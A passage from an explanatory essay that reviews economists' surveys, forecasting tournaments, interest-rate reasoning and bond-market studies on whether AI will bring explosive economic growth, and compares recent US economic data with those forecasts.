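The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 are the most surprising, because by then AI would have had at least 15 more years to improve. Robots that can work in any factory would meet most of the conditions in Binder's calculation, which gives growth of 26 percent a year or more. The median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent, with a range of 1 to 7 percent.

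Part of the gap may exist because respondents were told that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that laws, customs or practical difficulties could delay its use. Some respondents also departed from the premise, mostly by assuming slower progress in robotics than the scenario describes. The survey is good evidence of what economists expect from very capable AI that spreads slowly, but much weaker evidence of what they would expect from superintelligence.

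Forecasters' views on AI's abilities may be changing faster than their views on economic growth. A separate panel that answered in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but Karger and colleagues report that its economic forecasts were hardly different.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) argued that such forecasts differ mainly because people disagree about AI, not about economics. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For GDP growth up to 2030, the variance breaks down as follows.

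| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread is uncertainty that economists share. Their disagreement over AI's economic effects is about 50 times as large as their disagreement over its pace.

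Disagreement about AI's pace can matter in that last comparison only if people think the pace affects growth. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability below 7 percent, and another quarter gave it more than 20 percent. If rapid progress raises growth to only 3.3 percent, moving from 7 to 20 percent changes the overall forecast by about 0.1 points. If it raised growth to 30 percent, the same move would change the forecast by 3.6 points. Karger and colleagues also counted any growth rate above 10 percent as 10 percent, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate. This is reasonable for a survey of economists, but it removes the outcomes in dispute between economists and people who expect explosive growth.

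Cunningham's chart and tables list forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to about 30 in GATE, Epoch AI's model of investment in AI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that forecasts at the two ends of the range differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

The low forecasts agree partly because they share methods and assumptions. The International Monetary Fund projects that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year in Europe, the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects 0.15 points in the United States, and researchers at the European Central Bank project about 0.3 in the euro area. The IMF and the central bank researchers use Acemoglu's method, and the IMF and Penn Wharton share his assumption that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the tasks AI could affect. If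 that figure is too low, the forecasts that use it are too low as well.

At the high end, Korinek and Suh get their 18 percent by assuming AGI, and they don't say how likely AGI is. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, says he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. The chart therefore compares what some economists expect with what some models produce under generous assumptions. The AI experts in the survey had the same median forecast up to 2029 as the economists, which suggests that people who work on AI have less extreme expectations on average than the best-known predictions from their industry. This conclusion is tentative because only 27 respondents were from AI companies.

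### Why argument has changed so few minds

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes two attempts to bring forecasters closer together through discussion, neither of which succeeded. This suggests they didn't disagree only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments. In a 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the probability that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. They then exchanged arguments and were rewarded for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards, the experts' median was still 25 percent and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case to its satisfaction, and their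 forecasts didn't converge either.

According to the essay, the two groups disagree because the arguments are weak and their starting beliefs are strong. By the rules of probability, evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't should move one person from 5 to about 10 percent and another from 25 to 40 percent, so they would still disagree. To bring the first person up to 25 percent, the evidence would have to be more than six times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't.

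No growth model provides evidence that strong. The essay's example is Jones and Tonetti's paper, whose simulations produce either slow growth or infinite income depending on the assumptions, so readers can keep whichever view they started with. This seems to explain why people still disagree, but not why the superforecasters moved further away from the experts. It also doesn't help an outsider judge whose starting beliefs are better.

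Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree with technologists that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They recommend asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years. Doubling income in that time, which most people would find impressive, takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase takes 16.6 percent.

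In their view, double-digit growth requires five things at once: automation that spreads quickly through the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever machines produce, enough buyers and investment, no cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value, and much faster technological progress because AI does the research. The faster technological progress may not be necessary, since Binder's calculation doesn't assume it and depends almost entirely on rapid, widespread automation.

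They have also bet that US GDP per person will grow less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their claim about double-digit growth, because growth of 12 percent would prove the claim wrong but they would still win the bet.

### What interest rates should show

Unlike people answering a survey, investors lose money if their predictions are wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues for using long-term real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, to judge whether investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

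Suppose someone lends a dollar for a year. The interest has to compensate her for three things. She would rather have the dollar now. If she expects to be richer next year, an extra dollar will mean less to her then. And she may not be alive to spend it. Written as an equation, this is approximately

r = ρ + γ × g + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. As in Jones's models, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

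With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, expected growth of 1 percent gives a real interest rate of 2 percent. In late 2023, Chow and colleagues described that rate as close to actual rates in rich countries. If everyone expected growth of 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent. If they expected growth of 1 percent and a 10 percent yearly risk of extinction, it would be 12 percent. People have less reason to save if they expect either abundance or extinction, so both expectations should raise interest rates.

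Chow and colleagues published the original version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. They point out that real interest rates for 30 to 50 years ahead are low, and conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets are badly wrong.

At a real rate of 2 percent, a promise of $1 in 30 years costs 55 cents today. If there is a 20 percent chance that the dollar will be worthless to its owner, because she will be dead or so rich that she doesn't need it, the price falls by 20 percent to 44 cents, which corresponds to a real rate of 2.7 percent. The table shows how many percentage points other probabilities would add to the real rate.

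| Chance that the money is worthless by the time the bond pays | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 7.7 |

(Fast growth has the full effect only if it starts well before the bond pays. After five years at 30 percent, people are 3.7 times as rich, and with γ at 1 an extra dollar is still worth about a quarter as much to them as before.)

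A real rate near 2 percent is strong evidence that investors don't put the chance of extinction within ten years at 50 percent. It is much weaker evidence against a 20 percent chance over 30 years, because ordinary changes in saving, inflation policy or government debt can easily move long-term rates by 0.7 percentage points. A 5 percent chance of extinction, the median AI researcher's estimate, would have an almost undetectable effect on long-term rates.

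The equation has some support in the data. Chow and colleagues find that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada have been followed by higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In a larger set of countries, real rates also rise when professional forecasters raise their growth forecasts. But all these observations come from economies with ordinary growth rates, so applying the relationship to growth of 30 percent is a long extrapolation.

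Uncertainty can also make the interest rate fall when expected growth rises, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. This subtracts γ² × variance / 2 from the rate. With γ = 2 and an impatience of 1 percent, certain growth of 1 percent gives a rate of 3 percent. If expected growth rises to 4 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate falls to 1 + 8 − 8, or 1 percent.

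Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept one version of this point. If AI creates goods that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people may want to save for them even though they expect to be rich. Expecting growth would then leave interest rates unchanged, although expecting extinction would still raise them.

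### Bond yields when new models come out

If AI matters to bond investors, news about AI should move yields. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They studied government bonds rather than shares because a share price also depends on the company's future profits.

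Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these release dates rather than rising. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. The pattern held when they left out any one, two or three releases, and when they allowed for other economic news.

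This is the opposite of what the equation predicts if investors expect faster growth or greater danger. Taken literally, with γ at 2, the equation implies that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. It would be odd if faster progress in AI made investors think both explosive growth and extinction were less likely. The size of the effect is also implausible. If every release had lowered the yearly probability permanently, 30 releases would have lowered it by 2.9 points in total. Unless other news raised it again, investors in November 2022 must have put the chance of an extreme outcome over 30 years at almost 60 percent.

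Andrews and Farboodi therefore discuss other explanations. One is that AI makes shareholders richer but threatens the incomes of people who buy safe bonds, who then save more. Another is that the gains go to rich households, which save much of them. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. In work that Andrews and Farboodi cite, good news about AI improves the government's future finances and so makes its debt safer. Under each explanation, yields can fall while investors expect more growth.

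*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, a follow-up that builds on the same test, gives a hint about which explanation is right. Andrews and Farboodi report that it finds yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developer can run, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. That fits the explanations based on ownership, since a closed model leaves more of the gains with one company. It fits the explanation based on government finances less easily, because open models should raise tax revenue too.

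Based on these studies, bond investors probably react to AI news. But the studies don't show what investors believe, because the fall in yields could come from either higher or lower expectations of growth.

### Why markets may be poor judges of extremes

One reason to give bond prices less weight is that few traders may have a view about explosive growth or extinction. A minority with such views could in principle correct the price. If they thought interest rates were too low, they could borrow 30-year bonds and sell them at 55 cents. If the rate soon rose from 2 to 4 percent, they could buy the bonds back at 30 cents. They would profit as soon as other investors came to agree with them, long before any catastrophe.

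But they would have to keep the bet open until then, perhaps for years, in one of the largest markets in the world. If nobody else came to agree before the catastrophe, they would never collect. Low rates therefore reflect the beliefs of large investors, who have no special knowledge of AI and probably read economists' forecasts, so bond prices and surveys of economists may be less independent than they look.

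Extinction risk is also hard to infer from asset prices because no asset pays out after extinction. A higher risk lowers the value of all payments due on a given date by the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi note that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date therefore can't reveal a change in that risk.

For the same reason, pessimists and optimists about AI often buy the same things. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, recalls that people worried about AI safety mostly advised him to buy shares, for instance in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and may then kill everyone, but only the first belief is useful to an investor.

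High prices for AI shares can reflect investors' fear that AI will make them poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical investor's share of it, so her consumption falls by a quarter. AI companies' dividends more than triple at the same moment, so their shares work like insurance, paying most when she is poorest. If such a leap has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, AI shares in the model cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. A risk of extinction narrows this gap, because investors who die can't use the payout.

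AI agents wrote nearly all of this paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In the preface, Chen warns that one of the paper's propositions is wrong as stated, but it is not the one about share prices. The doubling depends on numbers chosen for illustration, and high expected profits would also explain expensive AI shares. Still, the model is a good reason not to read a rising stock market as a forecast of abundance for everyone.

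### The economy so far

The economic data have the advantage of not depending on anyone's beliefs. The table compares recent US figures with the surveyed economists' forecasts for 2030. The growth rates are five-year averages.

| | Recent figure | Forecast for 2030 | Forecast for 2030 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% (2021–2025) | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% (2025) | 1.2% | 2.0% |
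| Growth of labour productivity | 1.9% (2025) | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62% (February 2026) | 61% | 59% |
| Labour share | 55.5% (2025) | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Working hours that use generative AI | 3.4% (2024) | 10.1% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of electricity use | 1% (2024) | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Output and productivity are growing at ordinary rates. If AI raised growth moderately, the change would take a long time to detect, because growth in total factor productivity is noisy from year to year. If it typically strays 1.5 percentage points from its average, telling a true rate of 1.2 percent from one of 2.0 percent takes about 14 years of data. Growth of 30 percent a year would be detectable within months.

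Investment has changed much more than productivity. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested $448 billion in 2025, equal to about 1.5 percent of US GDP. Not all of that went into AI or was spent in the United States, but in 2023 Goldman Sachs had expected US investment in AI to approach 1 percent of GDP only by 2030. The companies evidently expect large returns, but they invested less than a fiftieth of the $25 trillion that GATE's all-knowing planner would have invested in 2025. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if it never produces anything useful, so some of the recent growth reflects spending on AI rather than gains from it.

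The evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors that found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Another study found that employment in the most exposed American sectors has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. The overall mix of occupations has stayed broadly stable.

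These figures are equally consistent with the economists' median forecast and Acemoglu's much lower one. They are evidence against the view that AI would have transformed the economy by now, and against GATE's default settings, under which world growth would have to jump to 23 percent in 2027. They don't show which of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 is more likely, because the scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027. They also don't show whether weak links are keeping growth slow or an explosion is in its early stage, when growth in Davidson and colleagues' model speeds up only modestly.
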